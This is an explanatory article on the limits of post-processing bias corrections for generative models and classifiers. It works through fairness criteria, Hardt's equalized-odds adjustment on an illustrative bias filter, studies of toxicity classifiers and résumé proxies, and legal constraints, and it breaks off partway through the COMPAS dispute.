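# The Limits of Correcting Bias at the Output of Generative Models

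## Where bias in generated text can be corrected

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue a prompt one piece at a time. That text contains stereotypes and records of unequal treatment, and the model reproduces some of both. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines "social bias" as unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal outcomes for them, that arises from historical and structural differences in power. The survey distinguishes allocational harm, in which people get unequal shares of something such as jobs or medical care, from representational harm, which occurs in the language itself through slurs, stereotypes or the omission of a group. The trait that defines the group, such as race, gender or caste, is called the protected attribute.

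Engineers can respond to bias by changing the model or by changing only its output. Output-level correction changes what a finished model produces without altering its weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text). Most of the theory about such corrections comes from older work on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as yes and no, where output-level correction is usually called post-processing. How much of that theory applies to generated text depends on what one wants to correct.

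### One assistant, three objects of correction

A company might use an AI hiring assistant for three jobs. The assistant reads each application and returns a yes or a no, drafts reference letters for people who leave, and writes manager training material with invented characters, such as a chief executive, a nurse, and a difficult client.

The yes or no is a decision about a person, and any bias in it is allocational. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) examines language-model screeners that return either a score from 0 to 100 or a yes/no shortlist decision, and concludes that the yes/no version is too coarse to reflect relevant changes in an applicant's qualifications. A system that always takes the most probable answer can also turn a slight preference into a nearly constant one. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), five of six models gave women a higher probability of the favourable answer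 than men in gender-swapped cases, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds, which is only one to two and a half percentage points near an even chance. One of the models gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 when a phrase gave no cue to gender, but 89% of its gendered top answers were "girl".

A reference letter is a single text about a real person. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) compared letters that ChatGPT and Alpaca wrote for men and for women. It tested word choice, style and invented content, and found significant gender bias. According to the summary in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), the letters described women as "warm" or "supportive" and men as "leaders" or "innovators". Newer models may do better. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) counted agentic words (ambition, assertiveness) and communal words (warmth, cooperation) in German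 résumés from several model families and found no broad gender difference. This weakens the 2023 result but doesn't overturn it, because a résumé is a drier genre than a letter and word counts catch only part of what the 2023 paper measured.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 30 times to create a CEO in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the invented characters were women. No single character is a mistake, because an invented CEO has no real gender for the text to get wrong. Only the mix of groups across many texts can be skewed, and judging that requires a target that somebody has to choose and defend.

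### Five places to intervene

People can act against bias at five stages in turning raw text into a finished letter, and Gallegos and colleagues catalogue methods for all five.

At the data stage, engineers change what the model learns from. They might swap gendered words to balance the examples, or drop every document that contains a word from a blocklist. Blocklist filtering misses harmful documents and tends to remove text written by people from minority groups.

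Training-stage methods change how the model learns, typically by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. One such penalty grows with the distance between the model's internal representations of paired words such as "he" and "she". Another approach rewards the model for text that a separate scorer rates as unbiased. These methods require access to a trainable model, and further training on a small data set can make the model lose information it learned earlier.

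The next place to correct bias is in the model's internal activations. An engineer looks for the direction in these vectors that predicts an attribute such as gender, and projects it out. But according to the survey, bias in these vectors is only very weakly related to bias in the model's downstream behavior.

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into words. A decoder can block certain words, lower their probability, or generate several candidate texts and rerank them. Blocking words misses some bias, because a text can express a stereotype without using any blocked word.

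The last stage is correcting the completed output. For the hiring assistant, this could mean changing the score needed for a yes, blocking a letter, or rewriting "He is the CEO" as "They are the CEO". These corrections don't require access to the model's internals, so they are often the only ones available to a company that rents its model. They also suit some kinds of bias better than others. A filter that inspects one text at a time can catch a demeaning letter, but it can't detect that the last thirty CEOs were women. Correcting the mix requires a record of many outputs or control over how the system samples them.

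Terms for these stages are inconsistent. *FairLangProc*, a software package for debiasing language models (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), uses the classical three-way split, in which pre-processors curate the training data, in-processors modify the learning, and post-processors affect the outputs. Gallegos and colleagues add "intra-processing" for changes to a trained model's behaviour at the time of use, including decoding. The definition of output-level correction covers only part of that category. It includes reranking finished candidates, which leaves weights and activations unchanged, but excludes projecting gender out of the activations at every word, even though this happens during decoding.

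Prompting is hard to classify because an instruction such as "avoid stereotypes" acts on the input rather than the weights or the output. The survey groups it with the data stage. Prompting is easy to use and popular, but the evidence that it works is poor. The survey cites one study in which instructions to promote diversity or gender equality failed to remove bias, and another in which biased and unbiased prompts led to similar outputs.

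### What counts as fair

Any correction needs a criterion, and the standard ones come from classification. Write Y = 1 if an applicant would in fact do the job well (the true label), Ŷ = 1 if the assistant returns yes, and A for the applicant's group. P(x | y) is the probability of x among cases where y holds. Suppose 200 people apply, with these made-up counts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
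| Would do well | 60 | 30 |
| – of these, assistant returns yes | 48 | 24 |
| Would not do well | 40 | 70 |
| – of these, assistant returns yes | 8 | 14 |
| All yeses, out of 100 | 56 | 38 |

The base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of a group whose true label is positive. Here it is 0.60 in Group 1 and 0.30 in Group 2. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share of suitable applicants who get a yes. It is 48/60 in Group 1 and 24/30 in Group 2, which is 0.80 in both. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the share of unsuitable applicants who get a yes. It is 8/40 in Group 1 and 14/70 in Group 2, which is 0.20 in both.

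Equalized odds is the condition that both of these rates are the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The assistant in the table satisfies equalized odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this criterion and a way to adjust a trained classifier's decisions to satisfy it. The paper also defined a looser version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates across groups. One attraction of both criteria is that a perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies them.

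Demographic parity asks for something simpler, namely that a yes be equally common in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).

The same assistant fails this, with 56% against 38%. The ratio of the two is 0.68, which also falls short of the 80 percent rule of thumb that comes up in American debates about disparate impact. A perfectly accurate assistant would fail as well, at 60% against 30%, and Hardt and colleagues count that against the criterion. Their other complaint is that parity can hold while something plainly unfair goes on. The textbook chapter *Classification* imagines a company that picks carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. With the same 200 applicants, that could look like this:

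| | Group 1 (careful) | Group 2 (at random) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and would do well | 36 | 12 |
| Yes, but would not do well | 4 | 28 |
| All yeses, out of 100 | 40 | 40 |

The hiring achieves perfect parity, but 28 of the 40 people hired from Group 2 will struggle, and the company may well conclude that people in Group 2 make bad employees.

Calibration within groups concerns scores. If the assistant outputs a number R between 0 and 1, then among people with a score of r, a share r should really be suitable, in every group:

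P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

| Score | Group 1: applicants | would do well | Group 2: applicants | would do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |

A score of 0.7 means the same thing in both groups here, since 56/80 and 14/20 both equal 0.7. Ordinary training often comes close to this without being designed to, if group membership can be inferred from the data. The chapter shows this for a standard income classifier on US census data. But when a language model rates a résumé out of 100, its ratings can't be assumed to have this property until someone checks them against outcomes.

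### Which object supplies what

Demographic parity requires a decision and a known group. Equalized odds also requires a true label, and calibration requires a label, a group and a score.

The yes/no decision can in principle supply all of these, though the label is the hardest to obtain. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives job performance as the natural label in hiring, but an employer only observes the performance of people it hired. The paper also argues that group criteria become intractable for general-purpose models, because there is no limit to the populations and uses involved. This argument is weaker for an assistant that screens for one job at one company, where somebody can at least record who applied and what happened to them.

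The subject of a reference letter is a real person, so their group is known, but the letter contains no decision and there is no "true letter" to check it against. One option is to add a classifier, for instance one that sorts letters into strong and weak. Gallegos and colleagues say the traditional fairness definitions then apply unmodified. The formulas do apply, and demographic parity of strong letters is easy to compute, but equalized odds still requires knowing who deserved a strong letter, which the classifier cannot determine.

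The more natural test for a letter is a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that differ only in how they signal the protected attribute. For example, an evaluator can give the assistant the same career history once for Kelly and once for Joseph, then compare the letters. The survey calls the corresponding criterion invariance. Applying it doesn't require a true label, but the evaluator must decide which differences matter.

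When a model invents a character, the character's group is a detail of the output rather than a known fact about an applicant in the input. Zheng and colleagues point out that the classical criteria rely on attributes being in the input and do not set a target for the output. Invented characters also have no labels or scores, which leaves only shares to compare, such as the percentage of CEOs who are women.

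### Guardrails are classifiers too

A bias guardrail is a component that checks generated text for bias and then passes, blocks, rewrites or replaces it. Many guardrails are themselves language models. *Output guardrails* (2024), a design record for the British government's GOV.UK Chat, describes a general-purpose guardrail that uses a single call to GPT-4o to judge whether to let through an answer the chatbot has written. The team chose one combined check over several separate ones because it was cheaper and faster and had tested well. They focused on the false positive rate, since every harmless answer that the check blocks makes the service less useful. They were willing to tolerate missed bad answers during a closed pilot.

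A guardrail is a classifier that sorts texts into acceptable and unacceptable, and it can flag harmless texts or miss biased ones. Fairness theory therefore applies to the guardrail's decisions about texts as well as to the assistant's decisions about people. For the guardrail, Y = 1 means that a text is biased, Ŷ = 1 means that the guardrail flagged it, and A is the group that the text describes or whose dialect it uses. Suppose the guardrail sees 100 harmless letters about each group and flags 5 from Group 1 and 15 from Group 2. Its false positive rates are 0.05 and 0.15, so a harmless letter about someone in Group 2 is three times as likely to be blocked or weakened.

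In this second use, where the guardrail judges the letters, each letter has the true label it lacked as generated text, because human readers can say whether it is biased. Readers will not always agree, but a company can collect their verdicts on a set of texts and use them to measure equalized odds for the guardrail in the ordinary way.

Guardrails do fail in this way. Toxicity detectors wrongly mark tweets in African-American English as negative more often than tweets in Standard American English, according to work that Gallegos and colleagues review, and methods that reduce toxicity can suppress the dialect altogether. *When the Top Answer Decides* reports a related failure with questions from BBQ, a benchmark that asks, for example, which of two people did something when the text gives no way to know. A gate on one model's answers let through 212 of 347. The stereotyped share of the answers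 rose from 0.76 to 0.85, which a count of only the stereotyped answers it stopped would not have shown. These figures imply that the gate removed about a third of the stereotyped answers and about three fifths of the others.

Checking the two parts separately is also not enough. Anthis and colleagues stress that fairness does not compose, meaning that a system may fail a fairness test even if each of its components passes one. The company therefore has to measure the output of the whole pipeline.

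### Proxies, and why hiding the group fails

Hiding the protected attribute from the assistant, by deleting the name, pronouns and photograph, mostly does not prevent discrimination. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness. It mostly fails because of proxies, which are features, such as a name, a college or a dialect, from which one can infer the protected attribute.

Weak proxies can reveal an attribute when they are combined. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A whole browsing history contains many such hints, and together they identify gender quite accurately. When an attribute is redundant in this way, a classifier trained without it learns essentially the same function from the other features.

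Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found that small details in a résumé can together reveal an applicant's gender. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for real Singaporean job advertisements and made 4,000 variants without names, which differed only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. They asked models to guess the applicant's gender and scored the guesses by F1, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 for perfect classification. With only languages listed, one model scored 0.474, no better than with nothing listed. Adding activities raised its score to 0.774, adding volunteering to 0.861 and adding hobbies to 0.980. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity.

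Along with making these guesses, the models treated applicants unequally. When résumés for jobs with no specific language requirement differed only in the language listed, all four models tested chose the version associated with Chinese applicants most often. *Beyond the Name* (2026) shows that forced-choice comparisons can produce a large gap from format and position alone. Tan's team removed much of this risk by running each main comparison in both orders and allowing ties.

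These hints were stereotypes by design, so the figures are near the upper limit. Real documents can reveal much less. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) took 8,992 human-written letters for an American medical residency, replaced names with placeholders and changed every gendered word to its female form. A classifier's F1 for the applicant's gender, averaged over men and women, fell from 0.999 to 0.577. Because 69% of the letters were for men, answering "male" every time would have beaten the classifier's 63% accuracy, which the paper calls well above chance. A fairer measure is the share it got right within each gender, which averaged 57%, compared with 50% for blind guessing, so a faint signal did survive.

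It is not even clear what unawareness would mean for free text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the grammar, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Many sentences in a reference letter depend on personal details in the same way.

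A company that hides the group by never recording it also cannot find out whether its assistant treats the groups differently. Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups all take the group, A, as an input, so the company cannot compute any of them.

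## Equalizing error rates after training

A company that records the group can correct unequal error rates as well as measure them. Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust a trained classifier's answers so that its error rates match across groups, without retraining it or looking at the features it uses. The adjusted classifier, called a derived predictor, computes each decision only from the original answer and the group, sometimes with added randomness. The method requires yes/no decisions and true labels, so it suits the hiring assistant's screening and the guardrail's verdicts, but not reference letters or invented characters.

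### The procedure, worked on a bias filter

Suppose a bias filter checks 700 texts in each of two dialects, and human readers judge half of each set to be biased. These counts are made up:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased texts | 350 | 350 |
| – of these, filter flags | 280 | 280 |
| Harmless texts | 350 | 350 |
| – of these, filter flags | 35 | 105 |
| Mistakes, out of 700 | 105 | 175 |

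The filter catches 80% of the biased texts in both dialects, but it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless texts in Group 1 and 30% in Group 2. Overall, it misclassifies 280 of 1,400 texts, an error rate of 20%.

The procedure starts from each group's error rates, written as the point (false positive rate, true positive rate). Group 1 is at (0.10, 0.80) and Group 2 is at (0.30, 0.80). Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. Hardt and colleagues assume exact knowledge of these rates, which no real sample provides. A rate of 30% measured on 350 harmless texts has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

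The next step is to find which points each group can reach. A derived predictor uses only the filter's output and the group, so within a group it has two settings: how often to flag a text the filter flagged, and how often to flag one it passed. Four extreme policies give the corners of the reachable region. Flagging nothing gives (0, 0), flagging everything gives (1, 1), and keeping the filter's outputs gives the original point. Reversing every output gives (0.90, 0.20) for Group 1 and (0.70, 0.20) for Group 2. By choosing among these policies at random, the company can reach any point in the four-sided region between them, but no derived predictor can reach a point outside it.

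Group 2's region lies entirely inside Group 1's because the filter works better on Group 1. At a false positive rate of 0.30, Group 1 could reach any true positive rate up to 0.844, including Group 2's 0.80. Group 2 can't reach Group 1's rates, however. To lower Group 2's false positive rate to 0.10, the company could do no better than release two thirds of the group's flagged texts at random, and the filter would then catch only 27% of the group's biased texts.

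Among the points in the overlap, the company wants the cheapest. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, that is (0.30, 0.80), Group 2's existing point. In general, let p(ŷ, a) be the probability that the corrected filter flags a text from group a to which the original filter gave the answer ŷ, and let r(y, a) be the original filter's flagging rate for texts with true label y in group a. The task is to choose four probabilities between 0 and 1 that minimise the expected cost, subject to

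p(1, 1) · r(y, 1) + p(0, 1) · [1 − r(y, 1)] = p(1, 2) · r(y, 2) + p(0, 2) · [1 − r(y, 2)], for y = 0 and y = 1.

The left side is Group 1's new rate and the right side is Group 2's. The objective and the constraints are linear in the four unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly. Adding more groups only adds unknowns and constraints.

The last step turns the chosen point into coin flips. Group 2 is already there, so its answers stay as they are. For Group 1, write p for the probability of keeping a flag and q for the probability of flagging a text that the filter passed:

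0.10p + 0.90q = 0.30

0.80p + 0.20q = 0.80

The solution is p = 33/35 and q = 8/35. The corrected filter therefore releases 5.7% of Group 1's flagged texts at random, and flags 22.9% of its passed texts at random. Here is what that does to Group 1's 700 texts:

| | Biased | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 280 | 35 |
| Released at random | 16 | 2 |
| Newly flagged at random | 16 | 72 |
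| Flagged after | 280 | 105 |

Both groups now have rates of 30% and 80%. Total mistakes rise from 280 (20%) to 350 (25%), and all 70 extra mistakes are harmless Group 1 texts that the filter now blocks. The filter works no better for Group 2 than before. The procedure equalized the rates by making the filter worse for Group 1, the group it had served better. With only yes/no answers to work from, the procedure could not have equalized the rates with fewer mistakes.

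The best common point depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A company most concerned about false positives, as the GOV.UK Chat team was, may do best to switch the filter off for everyone. In this example, that point, (0, 0), is the best common one if blocking a harmless text is more than about 2.7 times as bad as missing a biased one. For Group 1's texts alone, the filter would be worth running until that ratio reached 8.

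Equal opportunity, the looser criterion, is easy to misapply to a filter. Hardt and colleagues meant it to protect people with the advantaged label, such as suitable applicants or borrowers who would repay. Here, the texts that deserve protection are the harmless ones, labeled 0. Someone using the usual formula would compare true positive rates, find 80% in both groups, and conclude that nothing needed fixing. For a filter, the criterion should equalize only false positive rates. This still raises Group 1's false positive rate to 30%, but the filter catches 84.4% of that group's biased texts, and total error is 23.9% rather than 25%.

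### When the classifier gives a score

Many classifiers produce a score before a yes or no, and a company that can see the score has more options for equalizing error rates. Each cutoff has its own false positive rate and true positive rate. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every cutoff gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The closer the curve comes to the top left corner, the better the score separates positive cases from negative ones.

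Each group has its own ROC curve, and changing the group's cutoff moves it along that curve. Equal opportunity requires only that the groups have the same true positive rate, so one fixed cutoff per group is enough if the curves have no gaps. Language-model scores may well produce gaps, since a model that rates résumés out of 100 could give most of them one of a few round numbers.

Equalized odds is harder because the groups have to be at the same point, and two curves may meet only at their ends, where the classifier rejects everybody or accepts everybody. To get around this, the company can use two cutoffs in the group with the higher curve. It rejects everyone below the lower cutoff, accepts everyone above the upper one, and flips a weighted coin for anyone in between. This takes the group to a point below its own curve that the other group can also reach. Randomizing can't take a group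 above its curve, so the best true positive rate that all groups can share at any false positive rate is the one on the lowest curve. If the curves cross, the group that sets the limit depends on the false positive rate.

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved that a rule that always gives the same answer to the same input can satisfy equalized odds only if the data meet restrictive conditions. Randomized rules can satisfy equalized odds under mild assumptions, without resorting to a useless policy such as accepting everybody. The theorem concerns exact equality, so a company that tolerates a small gap in error rates may not need randomness.

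Tang and Zhang also worry about using chance in high-stakes decisions, since a criterion defined on groups is too coarse to describe what happens to an individual. In the filter example, chance alone decides against the 72 harmless texts, and the company can give the people who wrote them no other explanation. Tang and Zhang warn too that people may use a randomized system in ways that undo the randomness. If a text filter flips a new coin for each submission, the author of a flagged Group 1 text can resubmit it and will get through after about 18 attempts on average. The company could derive the coin flip from the text, so that the same text always gets the same answer, but then changing a comma would produce another flip.

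### Credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tried their criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which run from 300 to 850. A person counted as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. The protected attribute was race, with four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and black. They imagined a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default, so that a loan to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. Then they computed the most profitable cutoffs under five rules:

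| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing, so each group gets its most profitable cutoff | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Non-defaulters qualify equally often in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Non-defaulters qualify equally often, and so do defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Everybody qualifies equally often in every group | 69.8% |

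The race-blind rule cost the lender almost nothing, but under it black people who would have repaid had a significantly harder time getting a loan than other people who would have repaid. Under demographic parity, they had an easier time than the others. Equal opportunity reduced the lender's profit by 7.2% of the maximum, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity.

Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people. The rule can't use that extra accuracy, since it has to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. It also made the lender more cautious, so non-defaulters in all four groups were slightly less likely to get a loan.

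These percentages are not an estimate of what fairness costs a real lender. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account to show the difference between the criteria more clearly. The chance of default on an individual new loan was much lower, around 2%.

Hardt and colleagues defend the losses that equalized odds causes by pointing to the lender's incentives. Under the maximum-profit rule, a small group that the score predicts badly gets bad service, and the lender has little reason to care. Under equalized odds, the lender loses money until it learns to predict that group better, so the burden of uncertainty moves from the group to the company. This defence makes sense for loans but is less convincing for the bias filter, where the 70 extra mistakes directly affect Group 1's writers and the company notices only if they complain or leave. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in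 better features and more data first, and applying their adjustment only when that is no longer an option.

### Toxicity classifiers

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, tested the procedure on something close to a real bias filter. They trained more than a dozen language models to recognise toxic text in two collections, Jigsaw (roughly two million online comments on news articles) and HateXplain (about 19,000 posts from Twitter and the similar site Gab). They grouped the texts by topic rather than by author. For example, they compared texts that mention any religion with texts that mention none, and they did the same for race and gender. They measured unfairness as the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates.

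The Fair Score Transformer, which was tested alongside Hardt's linear program, changes the scores themselves. Among texts with the same true label, it brings the groups' average scores within a chosen tolerance of each other. The engineer then applies a cutoff to the new scores. Loosening the tolerance trades some fairness for accuracy, whereas Hardt's method offers a single solution. Both methods ran in seconds or minutes on a laptop, while training one of the larger models on Jigsaw could take up to a day on a specialised chip.

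On Jigsaw, the Fair Score Transformer cut the religion gap by about half with a 2% loss of accuracy, but the gains were uneven. For BERT, a widely used model from 2018, the gap fell from 0.18 to 0.08 for religion and from 0.10 to 0.05 for gender, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for race. The figure for texts about Muslims fell from 0.20 to 0.11, while the figure for texts about LGBT people stayed at 0.15.

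Error rates were harder to equalize on HateXplain. Hardt's method still shrank the gap substantially for every model shown, but in some cases balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on toxic texts and its accuracy on harmless texts) fell by more than six percentage points. The Fair Score Transformer helped less, and some of the improvements on the tuning data disappeared on the test data. A likely reason is that the test set had only 468 posts that mention religion.

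They also retrained each model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the arbitrary choices in training. For DeBERTa-large, the biggest model in the study, balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the religion gap on HateXplain ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A set of coin flips that fits one version of a classifier may therefore be wrong for the next, even if both look equally accurate. A company that rents its guardrail would have to measure the error rates again after every update.

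The study shows that the method works on text classifiers as well as on tables of numbers. Its models are small by current standards, at 400 million parameters or fewer, so the gap sizes it reports probably don't apply to the language models now used as guardrails.

### Labels the company can trust

The procedure equalizes error rates as measured against the recorded labels, so it misses errors that the classifier and the labels share. Tang and Zhang state that conditioning on the label makes sense only if the recorded label is unbiased. Baldini and colleagues read samples by hand and disagreed with several of the toxicity labels in their data.

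In the filter example, the filter flags 105 harmless Group 2 texts. Suppose the dialect is as hard for the human readers to interpret as it is for the filter, and they mark 78 of those 105 texts as biased. The labels then show only 272 harmless Group 2 texts, of which the filter flags 27, so the measured false positive rate drops from 30% to 9.9%. The measured true positive rate rises to 83.6%. The filter now appears to work slightly better for Group 2 than for Group 1, so the procedure would make it slightly worse for Group 2.

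In hiring, rejected applicants never get a label, so collecting more labels doesn't help unless the company hires some people it would otherwise have rejected.

### Knowing the group at decision time

Fitting the correction requires only aggregate counts, so an outside auditor could compute the probabilities without sharing individual records. Applying it is more intrusive, because the derived predictor needs the group as an input for every decision. Baldini and colleagues defined groups by topic, so they could identify the group from the text. Applicants can state their group on a form. But the company would have to guess a writer's dialect from the text, and some guesses would be wrong.

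Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, asked what happens if the group labels are wrong in the data used to fit the correction. They proved that fitting on such labels never widens the gap in either error rate, provided that two conditions hold:

- Among cases with the same true label and the same true group, mistakes in the group label are unrelated to the classifier's answers.
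- For each true label, the share of Group 1 with the wrong group label and the share of Group 2 with the wrong group label add up to no more than 1, and neither share is 1 by itself.

Wrong group labels make the groups look more alike, so the classifier seems fairer than it is and the procedure corrects too little. Suppose a random 20% of the group labels in the filter example are wrong. The measured false positive rates become 14% and 26% instead of 10% and 30%. The procedure then raises Group 1's actual false positive rate to 22.7% rather than 30%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 7.3 instead of closing. Total error is 23.2%, a bit lower than with perfect labels, because the procedure spoils fewer of Group 1's answers.

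They also tried this on real data, predicting whether 1,885 people had used various drugs in the past decade. To get inaccurate group labels, they guessed each person's gender from two personality scores, and 40% of the guesses were wrong. For amphetamines, fitting on the guesses still reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.085 to 0.076 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, the false positive gap grew from 0.052 to 0.073. It also grew when they used people's real gender, and they attributed this to the small sample.

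The first condition is the main concern with text. It plausibly holds in an example from Awasthi and colleagues, where a lender guesses race from surnames and creditworthiness from income. But a dialect detector and a bias filter use the same words as input. A text with few dialect features may both pass the filter and be assigned to the wrong group, so their mistakes are probably related. Awasthi and colleagues showed that even a moderate violation of the condition can leave the corrected classifier more biased than the original. In one test on census income data, they corrupted the group labels only where the classifier had made a mistake, and the bias grew sharply at moderate noise levels.

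Their proof also assumes that the true group is available when the classifier makes its decisions, and they leave the case where it isn't to future work. In the filter example, suppose the same detector, wrong at random 20% of the time, supplies the groups for both the fitting and the decisions. The false positive rates are then 20.2% for Group 1 and 31.8% for Group 2. The gap narrows from 20 points to 11.6, but Group 2's rate is now higher than the 30% it had before the correction, because some of its harmless texts are mistaken for Group 1 texts and included in Group 1's lottery.

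### Whether the law allows it

As of late 2026, neither American nor European law has a general rule on using someone's group to decide their case. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests, which appears to rule out group-specific cutoffs for a hiring assistant that counts as such a test. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, arguing that a duty to prevent even unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, its complaint also objected to race- and sex-conscious obligations on companies. These are a litigant's arguments rather than a ruling, and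 Colorado then repealed the law before it took effect. The replacement centres on transparency, as Levi and Ghaemmaghami explain in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), and starts on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, widened an existing permission to process sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. The permission had covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, and now extends to the organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems and models. The new article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows this processing only where it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, won't do. It also requires companies to delete the data once they have corrected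 the bias, which is hard to reconcile with a correction that uses the person's group in every decision. Permission to process the data also doesn't settle whether EU equality law allows a different cutoff for each group.

### Two situations that produce the same numbers

Error rates don't show why groups differ, even with perfect labels, known groups and a lawyer's approval. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this with two hypothetical situations that produce identical data but call for different moral judgements. Both can be illustrated with a lender, where A is the applicant's group (1 or −1) and Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and −1 if not. In both situations, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 would repay.

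In the profiling situation, the lender sees the applicant's financial record, X₂, which equals Y plus random noise. The record is related to group only through repayment. The lender also sees a feature such as the language spoken at home, which reveals the group but gives no other information about repayment. Because the groups repay at such different rates, the most accurate score is R = A + X₂, which gives an applicant from group 1 a higher score than an applicant from the other group with the same record.

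In the wealth situation, members of group 1 tend to be wealthier, but repayment depends only on the applicant's wealth, X₃. The most accurate score is therefore R = X₃, which does not use group membership.

Two applicants, one from each group, both have a score of 1. In the profiling situation, the applicant from group 1 has a record of 0, and the applicant from group −1 needed a record of 2 to get the same score. In the wealth situation, both have a wealth of 1 and the lender treats them identically. Yet in either situation the chance of repayment at score r is 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), which is 88% for both applicants. Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that label, group and score have the same joint distribution in the two situations. Any test that uses only these three quantities, including equalized odds, demographic parity and calibration within groups, must therefore give the same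 result in both situations.

Neither score satisfies equalized odds, and the correction in both situations is to subtract A from the score. In the profiling situation, subtracting A removes the group bonus and leaves the financial record, which is what most people would want. In the wealth situation, it makes the lender demand more wealth from members of group 1 than from members of group −1 for the same loan. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a form of "corrective discrimination". Some people would defend it as affirmative action and others would object, but it is a different policy from removing a bonus, and the lender can't tell from the error rates which policy it has adopted.

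Examining the features doesn't show which account is correct either. A data set that contains every applicant's language, financial record and wealth, with X₃ = A + X₂, can be consistent with both. Choosing between them requires knowing or assuming what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of equalized odds as grounds for investigation, and don't take the test's result as proof of fairness or unfairness.

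Similarly, the bias filter may flag more harmless texts in Group 2 because it treats the dialect itself as a sign of bias. Or it may react to something that signals bias in either dialect, such as slurs, which Group 2's writers quote more often when complaining about them. Error rates alone can't separate these explanations, but an evaluator might be able to by making counterfactual pairs, rewriting harmless Group 2 texts in Group 1's dialect to see whether the filter stops flagging them.

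## Checking which fairness goals can hold together

Equalizing a filter's error rates can break another fairness goal that seems just as reasonable. Sometimes a better correction would satisfy both goals, but some goals conflict arithmetically, so no correction can satisfy both. Researchers worked out the arithmetic in 2016 and 2017, during a public debate about a tool that American courts use.

### The COMPAS dispute

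COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its vendor, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up which of them the police arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score above 4 as a flag:

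| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| – of these, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| – of these, flagged | 805 | 349 |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had missed 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

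Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same thing for both groups. In ProPublica's own counts, 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. This share is the flag's precision, and equal precision across groups is called predictive parity. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, called ProPublica's statistics faulty and defended COMPAS by arguing that its scores were calibrated.

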